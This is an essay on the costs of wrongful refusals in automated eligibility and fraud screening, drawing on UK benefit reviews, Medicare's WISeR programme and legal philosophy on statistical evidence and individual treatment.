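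The nine-to-one ratio is invented, but in most services for people in need, wrongful refusals probably do more harm than wrongful approvals. Some of that harm is irreversible. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece against automated refusals, describes Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter just before Christmas 2022. They qualified for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, but Texas's automated eligibility system refused them. A later payment could replace the money but not undo the weeks in the car, whereas an agency can at least ask for an overpayment back.

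Asking claimants to return overpaid money also does harm. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) defends its checks on benefit claims partly by arguing that overpayments can push claimants into debt. A wrongly approved operation may expose a patient to risk without any benefit, and a wrongly approved loan may end in a default that ruins the borrower's credit record. So b includes more than the agency's money, and the ratio will differ between services.

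The harm from a wrongful refusal also differs between clients of the same service, such as Mrs Pardoe and a fit man of 66. A single cut-off ignores this difference. Separate cut-offs would account for it only if officials could estimate harm as well as eligibility, and they could get that estimate wrong too.

The rule also depends on p being accurate. Suppose the model gives each client in a group a 0.92 probability of being ineligible, but only 80 in every 100 are. At nine to one, an agency following the rule would refuse them all, which would be a mistake. The agency can discover the problem only by checking some of the people it would otherwise refuse.

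### Adding a referral

An agency that is unsure can also pay to find out more. Let r be the cost of a referral, including the reviewer's time and the client's wait, and assume for now that the reviewer always reaches the right answer. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, analysed this kind of choice in 1970. His "reject option" lets a machine decline to classify a character when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of passing it on. Applied to clients, it gives three rules:

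- Approve if p < r/b, because the expected cost of approval, pb, is then below r.
- Refuse if p > 1 − r/a, because the expected cost of refusal, (1 − p)a, is then below r.
- Refer everyone in between.

With a = 9, b = 1 and r = 0.3, the limits are 0.3 and about 0.967. The table gives the expected cost of each choice for four clients.

| Probability that the client is ineligible | Approve | Refuse | Refer | Cheapest choice |
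|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 8.10 | 0.30 | Approve |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Refuse |

Suppose the same costs apply to Mrs Pardoe's claim to level 5. An official who has only the model's result and its record with clients in general would estimate a probability of about 64% that level 3 is enough, and should refer her. The nurse knows that Mrs Pardoe tells strangers she copes, and estimates the probability at about 23%. If the agency accepts the nurse's estimate, it should grant level 5 at once, because a further check would cost more than it is likely to save.

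Raising the cost of a wrongful refusal moves the upper limit closer to 1, but the limit never reaches 1. If a is 99, the limit is about 0.997, and some cases exceed even that. If a man applies for an old-age pension and his birth record shows that he is 40, the record could be wrong. But if fewer than three in 1,000 such records are wrong, refusing him straight away has a lower expected cost than a review. Automatic refusal can therefore be justified in a few cases even when wrongful refusals are very costly, and a complete ban needs some further reason, such as doubt that any model's probabilities can be trusted so close to 1.

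At these costs, referral mostly protects the budget rather than clients. Without it, the agency would approve everyone with p below 0.9, so referring clients between 0.3 and 0.9 prevents wrongful approvals but only delays approval for the entitled clients among them. Referral saves entitled clients from refusal only when p is between 0.9 and 0.967. If the agency usually refuses anyone above 0.5, however, referral protects many more of them.

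The range in which referral is worthwhile depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer is accurate. If the reviewer gets one case in ten wrong, for eligible and ineligible clients alike, referral costs r plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes, and the range shrinks from 0.3–0.967 to about 0.67–0.95. Most of the lost range is at the lower end, because a fallible reviewer may refuse a probably eligible client who would otherwise have been approved.

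A reviewer who only repeats the model's result is worse than no reviewer. For a client with p = 0.95, an immediate refusal has an expected cost of 0.45. If the reviewer confirms every refusal, the client still waits and the agency still pays for the review, which raises the total to 0.75. How often real reviewers do this has to be measured, but an agency can't assume that its review gives the protection in the formula just because a person's name is on the letter.

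### When most flags are false

Sellers of fraud and eligibility software often describe a model by the share of bad cases it catches and the share of good cases it wrongly flags. The threshold applies to a different figure, the probability p that a flagged client is ineligible. If 200 of 10,000 clients (2%) are ineligible, a model that flags 90% of them and 5% of the 9,800 eligible clients will produce 180 correct flags and 490 false ones. Only 27% of the 670 flagged clients are ineligible.

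If a wrongful refusal costs nine times as much as a wrongful approval, the agency would need p, the probability that a flagged client is ineligible, to be above 0.9 before refusing. With 2% of clients ineligible, p would be that high only if the model wrongly flagged no more than about 0.2% of eligible clients, rather than 5%. With a referral cost of 0.3, the options compare as follows:

| What the agency does with flagged clients | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Reviews | Total cost |
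|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses them all | 490 | 20 | 0 | 4,430 |
| Refers them all to an accurate reviewer | 0 | 20 | 670 | 221 |
| Ignores the flags and approves them | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Refusing every client the model flags does about 22 times as much harm as using no model. Even careful review of every flagged client is slightly worse than using no model, and it becomes worthwhile only if the agency can bring the cost of review below about 0.27. The model's accuracy of 94.9% is lower than the 98% the agency would achieve by approving everyone.

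The same model's flags would be right much more often where more clients are ineligible. If 20% were ineligible, it would produce 1,800 correct flags and 400 false ones, so 82% of its flags would be right. An agency that buys a tool because of its results elsewhere can therefore find that far more of the flags are false than it expected, even if the tool catches the same share of ineligible clients.

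Real systems have been much worse than the invented one. The Contrarian's article cites the MiDAS system, which Michigan used to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its flags were wrong, and the state paid $20 million. If a wrongful refusal does nine times as much harm as a wrongful approval, refusing 100 people flagged this way would do 837 units of harm, while paying them all would do 7.

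### Reviews of Universal Credit

In 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) set up Targeted Case Review, a programme in which agents check whether existing claims are correct for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes. According to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), agents had completed 1,149,940 reviews by March 2025 and found something incorrect in 243,600 of them, or 21%. They found nothing wrong in about 906,000.

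The 21% measures something different from the 27% in the invented example. The agents were looking for any error, including underpayments by DWP. An error doesn't always mean the claimant is ineligible, since someone entitled to Universal Credit may receive slightly too much of it. The figure is also not a model's hit rate. The minister Andrew Western told Parliament in December 2024 that DWP did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select these cases, in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024).

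The share of reviews that found an error fell as the programme grew, from 32% in its first year to 24% and then 20%, probably in part because DWP started with the more doubtful claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) notes that 20% was below DWP's expectation, although savings over the three years, at £581 million, were 11% above it. DWP also gives a higher total of £1,168 million, which includes overpayments it expects the same work to have prevented in later years. That comes to about £1,000 per review, before subtracting the cost of the agents or accounting for the burden on claimants.

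In November 2026 it emerged that DWP was testing a machine-learning model to help choose which claims to review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says that staff will always decide the reviewed cases and that the model does not determine whether someone's payment changes or stops. Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's most senior official, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. DWP will keep some selection criteria secret to stop people from gaming them.

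A month earlier, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) recorded an MP asking how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. DWP replied that it did not use such models to refer claims *directly* for fraud investigation. This is compatible with the trial, since a case review is not necessarily a fraud investigation and a trial is not necessarily routine use. But DWP gave none of the rates the MP had asked for, which are needed to judge whether the model helps.

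A good argument for using a model here is that it could reduce the number of correct claims reviewed. In 2024–25, agents carried out 923,630 reviews to find 187,800 incorrect claims. If a model doubled the success rate to about 40%, they could find the same number with roughly 470,000 reviews, and about 454,000 fewer people with correct claims would be reviewed. But claimants would benefit only if DWP did fewer reviews, and it could instead use the model to find more errors with the same number.

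DWP's record with an earlier model gives limited grounds for confidence. That model flags risky requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments that claimants later pay back. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, DWP says the model identifies high-risk advances about three times as well as a control group. A control group is the right comparison, but the ratio alone doesn't show how many flags are false. If 2% of the control group were high-risk, for instance, 6% of flagged requests would be, and the other 94% would be flagged wrongly. DWP told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff reviewed and rejected. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* notes that this was a small fraction of the fall in fraudulent advances, most of which came from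 other controls.

The harm a false flag does depends on how the agency responds to it. DWP used to let its AI suspend Universal Credit payments automatically but later dropped the policy, and experts welcomed the change in Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*. The same flag can leave a claimant without money for rent or lead only to a request for a bank statement. An agency can therefore reduce the harm of false flags by changing its policy, without improving the model.

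But even a review that stops no payments can do serious harm. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman, whom it calls Jane, with a history of suicidal thoughts. A review from August 2024 to July 2025 ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, although a complaints body, the Independent Case Examiner, found that DWP had given her wrong advice about her service charges. DWP began another review less than three months later, despite a rule that it should wait at least six. Her doctor told the department that Jane believed the reviews were damaging her mental health. DWP opened another review in November 2026. That month the Examiner upheld a second complaint because DWP had ignored her requests to speak to its welfare team, and DWP told her she would face no more reviews.

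The article does not connect any of these reviews with the machine-learning trial, and one case can't show how often such harm occurs. But the case does show that r can be enormous for a particular person, and that DWP had information about the danger that it could have considered when it decided to review her again. A recent review should also make the next one less useful, since it has already corrected the errors it found. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through reviews and concludes that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. Interviews like these are a better guide to r than the £100 the Examiner recommended for Jane, because that was a consolatory payment, not an estimate of the harm.

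### Who sets the costs

Someone has to choose a and b, or a cut-off that implies them, and it matters who bears the consequences. A caseworker whose manager criticises overpayments but never hears about wrongful refusals has a personal reason to refuse, and a company that earns more when it refuses has a stronger one.

WISeR, a programme in Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for people over 65, began in six states on 1 January 2026. Contractors use AI to help screen certain services that doctors have ordered, either before treatment or before payment. The Contrarian's article calls WISeR a system that "profits by saying no", objecting that Medicare pays these contractors out of the savings from their denials.

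The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gave a different account when it announced WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in 2025. It argued that stopping unnecessary procedures protects patients as well as taxpayers. CMS chose services it considered prone to fraud, waste or inappropriate use, such as skin substitutes and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, and left out emergency care and services for which delay would put patients at substantial risk. Only a licensed clinician can decide that a request does not qualify, doctors can resubmit refused requests, and Medicare's coverage rules and appeal rights stay the same. CMS also said it would adjust contractors' payments based on the quality of their work.

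The rationale is reasonable as far as it goes. A pointless knee operation harms the patient, so a wrongful approval does more harm here than in a food-stamp programme. Leaving out urgent services also removes some of the cases in which a wrongful refusal would do the most harm. The payment terms could still undermine the rationale, depending on how much a contractor loses when it refuses wrongly.

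Suppose, with invented figures, that a contractor earns $1,000 for denying a $10,000 service, and that a successful appeal costs it $5,000, including the returned fee. If one in ten wrongly refused patients appeals and wins, a wrongful denial has an expected cost of only $500, so the contractor profits from denying everyone, even patients who plainly qualify. To make it refuse only when the probability that a patient doesn't qualify is above 0.9, Medicare would have to raise the cost of each successful appeal to $100,000. Medicare could also audit a random sample of denials, which would catch more wrongful ones, so a smaller penalty would be enough. Requiring a clinician's signature helps less than it seems to if the clinician works for the contractor.

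A flat fee per review would remove the reward for refusing, but also the reward for finding waste, and a contractor might then approve everything to save effort. However it pays contractors, the public agency should set the ratio of a to b, publish it, and design the payments around it. An elected government can publicly defend a ratio of three to one or ten to one. A contractor has no standing to choose the ratio, and nobody is there to defend a cut-off that a developer left at its default setting.

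### When places are fixed

So far, approving one client has taken nothing from another. But in a shelter with 40 beds and 100 applicants, 60 people will go without a bed whatever the values of a and b. Every wrongful approval therefore also causes a refusal, and an official who gives one applicant the benefit of the doubt takes a bed from another.

A shelter with too few beds can't refuse only the applicants whose probability of ineligibility is above a threshold of 0.9. Suppose a wrongful approval has a cost of 1 and a wrongful refusal a cost of 9, and one bed is left for two applicants, whose probabilities of ineligibility are 0.1 and 0.2. Giving the bed to the first has an expected cost of 0.1 for the approval and 7.2 for refusing the second, or 7.3 in all. Giving it to the second has an expected cost of 0.2 plus 8.1, or 8.3. The shelter should therefore serve the people most likely to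 qualify, and the cut-off becomes the probability of ineligibility of the last person who gets a bed. If demand is high enough, the shelter will turn away someone who is 90% likely to be entitled, even though her probability of ineligibility is far below 0.9.

Differences in harm still matter. If the second applicant would suffer three times as much from a night outside, she should get the bed despite the greater doubt about her. The shelter should tell the other applicant that it has run out of beds, not that she is ineligible, because a record of ineligibility could count against her the next time she applies.

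Universal Credit and Medicare cover for knee surgery, like the pension office's payments discussed earlier, have no fixed number of places, so a shortage of places doesn't justify refusing people. Even the number of beds is usually a budget decision, so an agency that cites a shortage should be able to say who decided on 40 beds.

Ranking clients also affects groups in ways unrelated to prediction errors. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two ways of sharing out scarce places. Under *hierarchical* prioritization, an agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, and everyone in the category where places run out has an equal chance of getting one. Under *weighted* prioritization, each category gets a fixed share of the places. They assume no discrimination within categories, so any difference between groups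 comes from how the scheme ranks or weights the categories.

Moon and Guha measure the difference between two groups' chances both by subtraction and by division. Suppose 40% of one group and 1% of another get a place. The gap is 39 percentage points, and the first group's chances are 40 times as good. If a slightly larger budget raises both rates by one point, the gap is still 39 points, but the ratio falls to about 20. They show that under a strict ranking, such ratios can grow without limit as places become scarcer, even when the gap is small. They also suggest that people waiting for help feel the ratio more than the gap, which is plausible, though their mathematics can't establish it.

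One example uses shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024 and ranks families ahead of single adults. Refugees make up a larger share of the families than of the single adults. With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, or 468 people, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get a place under the strict ranking. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it means refugees are 26% more likely to get a place. If families get 70% of the places and single adults 30%, that advantage falls to 13%.

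It is hard to say whether the smaller difference is an improvement. The 30% share gives single adults about 140 places that would otherwise have gone to members of families. If families do suffer more without housing, giving those places to single adults reduces the inequality between refugees and others but increases the total harm. The case for weighting is stronger when the ranking is doubtful, because the agency then loses less by departing from it. Moon and Guha chose the weights arbitrarily and present the example as an illustration. Even so, they are right that a city's choice of priorities can create large relative differences, and a more accurate model would not remove them.

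### Who waits when the model is unsure

Referral also burdens some groups more than others. A model is usually less certain about people who resemble few of the cases in its training data, so a rule that refers uncertain cases will send more of them to review. For example, among 1,000 creditworthy applicants with long credit histories and 1,000 with short ones, the model might refer 50 of the first group and 300 of the second. Even if the reviewer approves all 350, six times as many applicants with short histories have to wait for their loans, and some will lose the flat or car they needed the money for.

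*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling uncertain predictions under British law. They are *selective abstention*, in which the system hides the prediction and the official decides unaided, and *selective friction*, in which the official sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag. The paper argues that both can amount to unlawful discrimination if the uncertain cases are concentrated in particular groups. Under abstention, two equally creditworthy people can go through different procedures just because the lender has less data on people like one of them. The paper argues that a court could recognise this as a detriment under the Equality Act 2010, even though the same formula applies to everyone.

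They prefer friction on legal grounds, because it keeps the prediction available and a court is more likely to find it proportionate. They don't claim that it leads to better decisions. Officials often follow a model's result even when it is wrong, and one who sees a yellow flag might treat the uncertainty itself as a reason to refuse. Abstention prevents the official from copying the model, but it also discards the predictions the model got right.

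The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5. Entropy is symmetrical, so it treats a client who is 25% likely to be ineligible the same as one who is 75% likely to be, even though a wrongful refusal costs more than a wrongful approval. If a wrongful refusal costs a = 9, a wrongful approval b = 1 and a referral r = 0.3, the agency should refer clients between 0.3 and 0.967. An entropy threshold of 0.88 would flag only those between about 0.3 and 0.7. It would miss a client at 0.75, although refusing her has an expected cost of 2.25. Lowering the threshold to 0.21 would cover her, but it would also flag everyone between about 0.033 and 0.967, including thousands of people who almost certainly qualify. An agency should therefore use the costs to set the lower and upper limits for referral separately.

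Sargeant and colleagues also raise a problem with referral. In lending, nobody can yet know whether an applicant will repay, so the reviewer has no better access to the answer than the model does. Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer can find the right answer, which is realistic for Mrs Pardoe's present needs but much less so for forecasts. Referring a forecast to a reviewer may make the client wait longer for what is still a guess.

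False flags can also fall more heavily on some groups than others. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, told IBTimes UK that DWP's earlier tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. A higher flag rate alone doesn't prove that a tool is less accurate for a group, because that group's claims may contain errors more often. But if most flags are false, the group with more flags will usually also have more people reviewed unnecessarily.

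More data on the affected groups would reduce the uncertainty in some cases, and faster reviews would shorten the wait. An agency can also start the service while it checks. Mrs Pardoe could have nine hours of help a week from Monday and go down to four if a second visit found that four were enough. As long as the agency doesn't ask for the difference back, it pays for any hours she didn't need, and she gets her hot meals while it checks.

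## Whether refusing someone on a statistical score treats them as an individual

An agency that chooses its cutoff carefully will still refuse some clients because a model gives them too low a probability of qualifying. Some will object even if the probability is right. In an earlier example, a model gave Mrs Pardoe a 14% chance of moving into a nursing home within a year. If the agency requires at least 20% for level 5, she misses it because of what happened to strangers with records like hers, and she might complain that the agency has judged those strangers rather than her.

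### Other people's outcomes

Set out as an argument, her complaint has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An adverse decision must rest on facts about the person it affects.
2. A score rests on how other people with similar records turned out.
3. So a score alone cannot justify an adverse decision.

The claim about scores is only half true. The 14% depends partly on Mrs Pardoe's own age, diagnoses and hospital stays. Other people's records supply only the link between such facts and entering a nursing home. A points table doesn't use data on outcomes. Her 21 points came from her own answers and a scale that officials wrote, though they presumably had some idea of what people who can't shower alone tend to need.

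The nurse's judgement also has these two parts. She saw burnt pans and thought of a failing memory because the two have gone together in other people. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued at length in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* that what people call individual judgement also relies on generalization. A landlord's reference or an interviewer's impression is evidence about a client only because similar signs have gone with similar outcomes in other people.

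The demand for facts about the person therefore has to be more precise. If it means only that some facts about the client must enter the decision, nearly every score meets it, and the conclusion doesn't follow. If it forbids any use of what happened to other people, no nurse could refuse anyone either. Some fair refusals don't rest on facts about the person. When a shelter draws lots for its last bed between two equally needy applicants, the draw decides who is refused, and many people think this is the fairest way to choose.

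So the argument fails as it stands, but Schauer's reply doesn't show that all generalizations are equally good grounds for refusing someone. In some legal cases, a statistic seems to be the wrong kind of ground, no matter how high the probability is.

### The gatecrasher

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the best-known case in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 climbed the fence. Nobody issued tickets, and nobody can testify about any particular spectator. The organisers sue one spectator, A, for the price of admission. A civil court only needs to find that a claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that A climbed the fence is 0.501. By that standard A should pay, and so should every other spectator, even though 499 of the 1,000 already have. Most people find this plainly unjust.

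The discomfort remains even when the odds are better. *Statistical evidence and individual litigants* describes a football match with 1,000 spectators but only 100 tickets sold. A verdict against a random spectator for entering without a ticket would be wrong only one time in ten, yet it still seems wrong to give it. Ross notes in a survey of explanations for the puzzle that psychologists have confirmed this reluctance among people who aren't philosophers, and call it the Wells effect after a 1992 study.

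Yet courts rely on witnesses who make more mistakes than that. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes an eyewitness who identifies a bus that caused harm as one of the Blue Bus Company's. She is right about 70% of the time, and courts will accept her word. If nobody saw the bus but the company runs 70% of the buses on the route, the bus is about as likely to be the company's, but most people think the company should win.

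Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, explains the difference in terms of causes. In her example, a weaving cab makes a driver swerve and crash on a night when six of every ten cabs in town are red. That proportion has no causal connection with the accident. But if a witness says the cab looked red and she is right, the cab's colour caused her to say so. Evidence that Red Cab gave its drivers a drunken party that evening would help to explain the accident. Evidence can also share a cause with the accident, as when a red cab with a drunk driver hits a parked car four blocks further on. Thomson calls evidence with any of these causal connections *individualized*.

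She accepts that individualized evidence can be less reliable than a statistic, but she thinks it is valuable because it offers something like a guarantee. If a jury relied on the proportion of red cabs and reached a true verdict, it would be lucky. She compares this with a lottery in which Bert holds five of 100 tickets. His friend Alfred can be 95% sure that Bert will lose, but he doesn't know that Bert will lose, and he shouldn't tell him to throw the tickets away. The more someone stands to lose by relying on a mistaken assurance, the surer the person giving it must be that he has a guarantee.

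Thomson also answers the objection that all evidence is ultimately statistical. She grants that statistics may support every belief about causes, including the belief that the cab looked red because it was red. In that case, statistics affect how sure a juror can be of having a guarantee, but the juror still relies on a causal link. Statistics can also be individualized evidence. If the racial makeup of a firm's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, this suggests a policy of discrimination, which would also explain why the firm turned down a particular applicant.

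Another explanation is that statistical evidence is inferior because it lacks *sensitivity*, as Enoch and Fisher argue in *Sense and “sensitivity”* (2015). A belief is sensitive if the person wouldn't have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company's share of the traffic would have been the same.

Neither explanation makes every score objectionable. Nothing known about A separates him from the people who paid, whereas Mrs Pardoe's 14% reflects her heart failure, which could itself put her in a nursing home. By Thomson's account, her heart failure is individualized evidence even though a computer weighed it. The default rate in a borrower's postcode is more like the proportion of cabs that are red.

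Sensitivity is a bigger problem for Mrs Pardoe's points. She says she can shower alone although she can't, and she would say the same if she could. Her answer earns the same points either way, so a belief that she copes doesn't track the truth, even though it is based on her own words.

A guarantee is also too much to ask of a forecast. Nothing known today guarantees that a borrower will default next year, so a rule that required a guarantee would exclude a bank manager's prediction as well as a model's.

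### Verdicts and refusals

Some writers doubt that the gatecrasher case reveals any defect in statistical evidence. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that such evidence can be enough for liability. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, thinks the case misdescribes what courts do. A court asks whether the defendant committed a specified act, and the chance that A made any particular one of the rodeo's 501 fraudulent entries is only one in 1,000. This argument seems a little hasty, since the organisers could specify the act as A's own entry, whenever it happened.

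Schauer's point is more useful for fraud checks, where a model's score may indicate that a claim probably contains a false statement without identifying which one. Suppose that four entries on a form each have an independent 80% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84%, even though the agency can be only 80% sure about any particular entry. Schauer suggests that the law may be too reluctant to act on combined probabilities like this. But a benefits agency has a practical reason to be reluctant, because it can't work out what the client is owed until it knows which entry is wrong.

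Assessing someone's eligibility usually doesn't involve accusing them of anything. Nobody suspects Mrs Pardoe of wrongdoing when assessing how much help she needs, and refusing someone a loan doesn't imply that they did something wrong. This removes one reason for demanding such strong evidence. A court that is unsure can also leave the money with whoever already has it, but a shelter with one bed and two applicants must turn one away even if it is unsure which.

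Even courts don't always resist statistical evidence. In lawsuits over toxic substances, they treat purely statistical evidence as sufficient, according to *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*. In 1980 a Michigan appeals court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on the ground that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

The philosophers who developed the sensitivity account don't want it to set legal rules either. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) repeat their general scepticism about using the theory of knowledge to settle legal policy. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they and Fisher also offer an explanation based on incentives. If a court would hold A liable whether or not he paid, A has no reason to pay. They think this explanation, unlike the sensitivity account, does support conclusions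 about the law of evidence.

The incentive argument also applies to a lender whose score depends mainly on postcode, because borrowers can't improve such a score by repaying their debts. It hardly applies to home care, because an incentive can't make Mrs Pardoe's heart healthier.

The standards for liability therefore fit best where an adverse decision resembles a verdict, such as a decision to investigate someone for fraud, demand repayment or withdraw money that a client already lives on. They fit the refusal of a loan poorly. The refusal of a pension is an intermediate case, because it needn't accuse the applicant of anything, but everyone who qualifies is legally entitled to the money.

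### What a right to individual treatment could require

If every judgement generalizes, a right to individual treatment can't be a right to avoid generalizations. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political philosopher, proposed in 2011 that a decision-maker treats someone as an individual by using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. On this view, an agency may use a score as one piece of evidence, but it must also use better information when that is reasonably available. The nurse's comment about the untouched pills is already in Mrs Pardoe's file, so a decision that ignores it doesn't treat her as an individual.

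This account is easy to apply, but it encourages agencies to collect more information about people. By this account, a lender that reads a year of someone's bank statements treats her more as an individual, though she might prefer the cruder score. The word "reasonably" has to limit the intrusion on the client as well as the cost to the agency.

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that because people partly shape their own lives, treating them as individuals means giving reasonable weight to the choices they have made and not treating their future choices as already settled. A bank can do this by considering how a borrower handled her past debts, rather than assuming that she will default because her neighbours did. This account suits decisions about loans, jobs and parole, but it helps less in judging whether a client can climb the stairs, which is hardly a matter of choice.

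The computer scientist Reuben Binns takes individual justice to mean assessing each case on its own merits, and argues that this needs human judgement. Developers have usually settled how a model will combine facts before the client arrives. A person can notice that a fact nobody planned for is relevant, as the nurse did with the pans. Schauer's reply is still partly right, because the nurse draws on earlier clients to notice this. But she can also ask Mrs Pardoe about the pans and change her mind, which a fixed scoring formula can't do. An assessor who confirms forty scores in an afternoon doesn't exercise that judgement either.

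### Systems that people could endorse

In *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) judge the system rather than the single decision. Under their Reasonable Endorsement Test, an action is permissible only if it is allowed by principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. They draw on Kant, Rawls and Scanlon, who in different ways tie morality to terms people could accept from one another. Someone who applies the test must consider other people's burdens as well as her own, so an ineffective teacher can't reject a good evaluation system just because she would lose her job.

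Their main example is IMPACT, a system that Washington, DC's public schools used to find and remove ineffective teachers. The schools fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. A large part of the score came from a *value-added* model, which is meant to isolate a teacher's contribution to her pupils' results in annual tests. The American Statistical Association has warned that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores, and that rankings from such models are unstable. Alyson Perschke, who taught fourth grade, did so well in classroom observations that her evaluators asked to film her as a model for others. Her value-added result that year pulled her overall rating down to average.

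Rubel and colleagues don't think the harm to teachers is enough to make IMPACT wrong, since a school can be justified in firing someone. They ask whether the system is reliable, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it unfairly burdens some groups. A teacher whose pupils did badly because the classroom had no air conditioning isn't responsible for the result. Teachers might still accept a flawed score that only they could see, because little would depend on it. But IMPACT ended people's careers, and the burden was probably greatest for teachers in the poorest districts, where minority teachers were more likely to work.

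The test also applies to refused services. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her flat after an accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. Her building's manager used a screening product called CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details. No court had convicted Mikhail of a crime. The manager refused him without considering whether a man in his condition could commit one. Besides the material harm, Rubel and colleagues see a wrong in how little the Arroyos could find out.

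Responsibility is the hardest part of the test to apply to services. Home care *should* depend on things clients aren't responsible for, such as heart failure, and a pension depends on a date of birth. *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2020), which gives an earlier version of the argument, allows that teachers could endorse a system in which their jobs depended on population decline. So the test can't exclude every fact outside a person's control. For services, it would be better to ask whether the fact bears on what the service is for, as heart failure does for home care. An ex-partner's debts usually have no such bearing on a loan.

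The argument about unequal burdens is open to doubt. Rubel and colleagues imagine two versions of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In one, the tool wrongly rates about 13% of Black defendants as high-risk but only 7% of White defendants, because police stop and search Black people more often. In the other, the police don't discriminate and the error rate is 13% for everyone. They find the unequal version objectionable and the equal one perhaps acceptable, although the equal one is worse for White defendants and no better for Black defendants. But the example changes the policing along with the errors, so people who prefer the equal version may be objecting to the discriminatory searches rather than the unequal error rates.

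Whether a system passes the test also depends on the alternatives. A client who knew that a mediocre model wrongly refused fewer people than the caseworkers did could reasonably endorse the model, unless the agency could easily do better than both. Passing does not by itself justify a system, since Rubel and colleagues present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

### When every door uses the same model

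The Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor of Arkansas for a job after a background-check company confused her with a Catherine Taylor in Illinois who had faced a drug charge. According to Rubel and colleagues, she then found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her, including one that had screened her application for federal housing assistance. The first company told her it couldn't change the sources of its data, so the next employer to order an instant report would have seen the same charge.

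Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argue that the moral problem with arbitrary models comes from repetition like this. They start with a single lender and call its method arbitrary if the method serves the lender's aims badly. For instance, a model might give lower scores to everyone who went to a particular college because the few such borrowers in its training data happened to default. The lender loses good customers this way, but Creel and Hellman deny that it wrongs the applicants. An applicant who claimed to be wronged would have to say that the lender owes it to her to pursue its own profits efficiently, which would be a strange duty.

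An arbitrary refusal can still be wrong for some other reason. A lender that has promised to use certain criteria may owe it to applicants to use them. Refusing someone because of her race wrongs her even when race helps to predict repayment, so the wrong can't be that the refusal is irrational. Creel and Hellman are discussing fields like lending and hiring, where the law doesn't specify who should succeed. But when an agency refuses a pensioner for a silly reason, she has the simpler complaint that she was entitled to the money.

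When many lenders use the same model, its mistakes fall on the same people at every lender. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are unrelated, a good borrower who applies to all ten can expect one refusal on average, and the chance that all ten refuse her is one in ten billion. If they share a model, all ten refuse the same 100 of every 1,000 good borrowers and accept the other 900. The lenders' average accuracy is the same in both cases, and the shared model could also pass the usual tests of fairness between groups.

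A person whom every lender or employer turns away loses much of her freedom to plan her life, and Creel and Hellman think such exclusion needs a justification. A model that predicts well provides some justification, unlike an arbitrary one, because it serves the aims of lenders or employers. Even that may not be enough when the model shuts someone out of nearly every loan or job.

Breaking up a dominant supplier would help, but competing models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. In the Fragile Families Challenge, for example, the 160 entries tended to be wrong about the same families. Human decision-makers share some prejudices too, but their other mistakes vary more from person to person, so a client misjudged at one office is less likely to be misjudged in the same way at the next.

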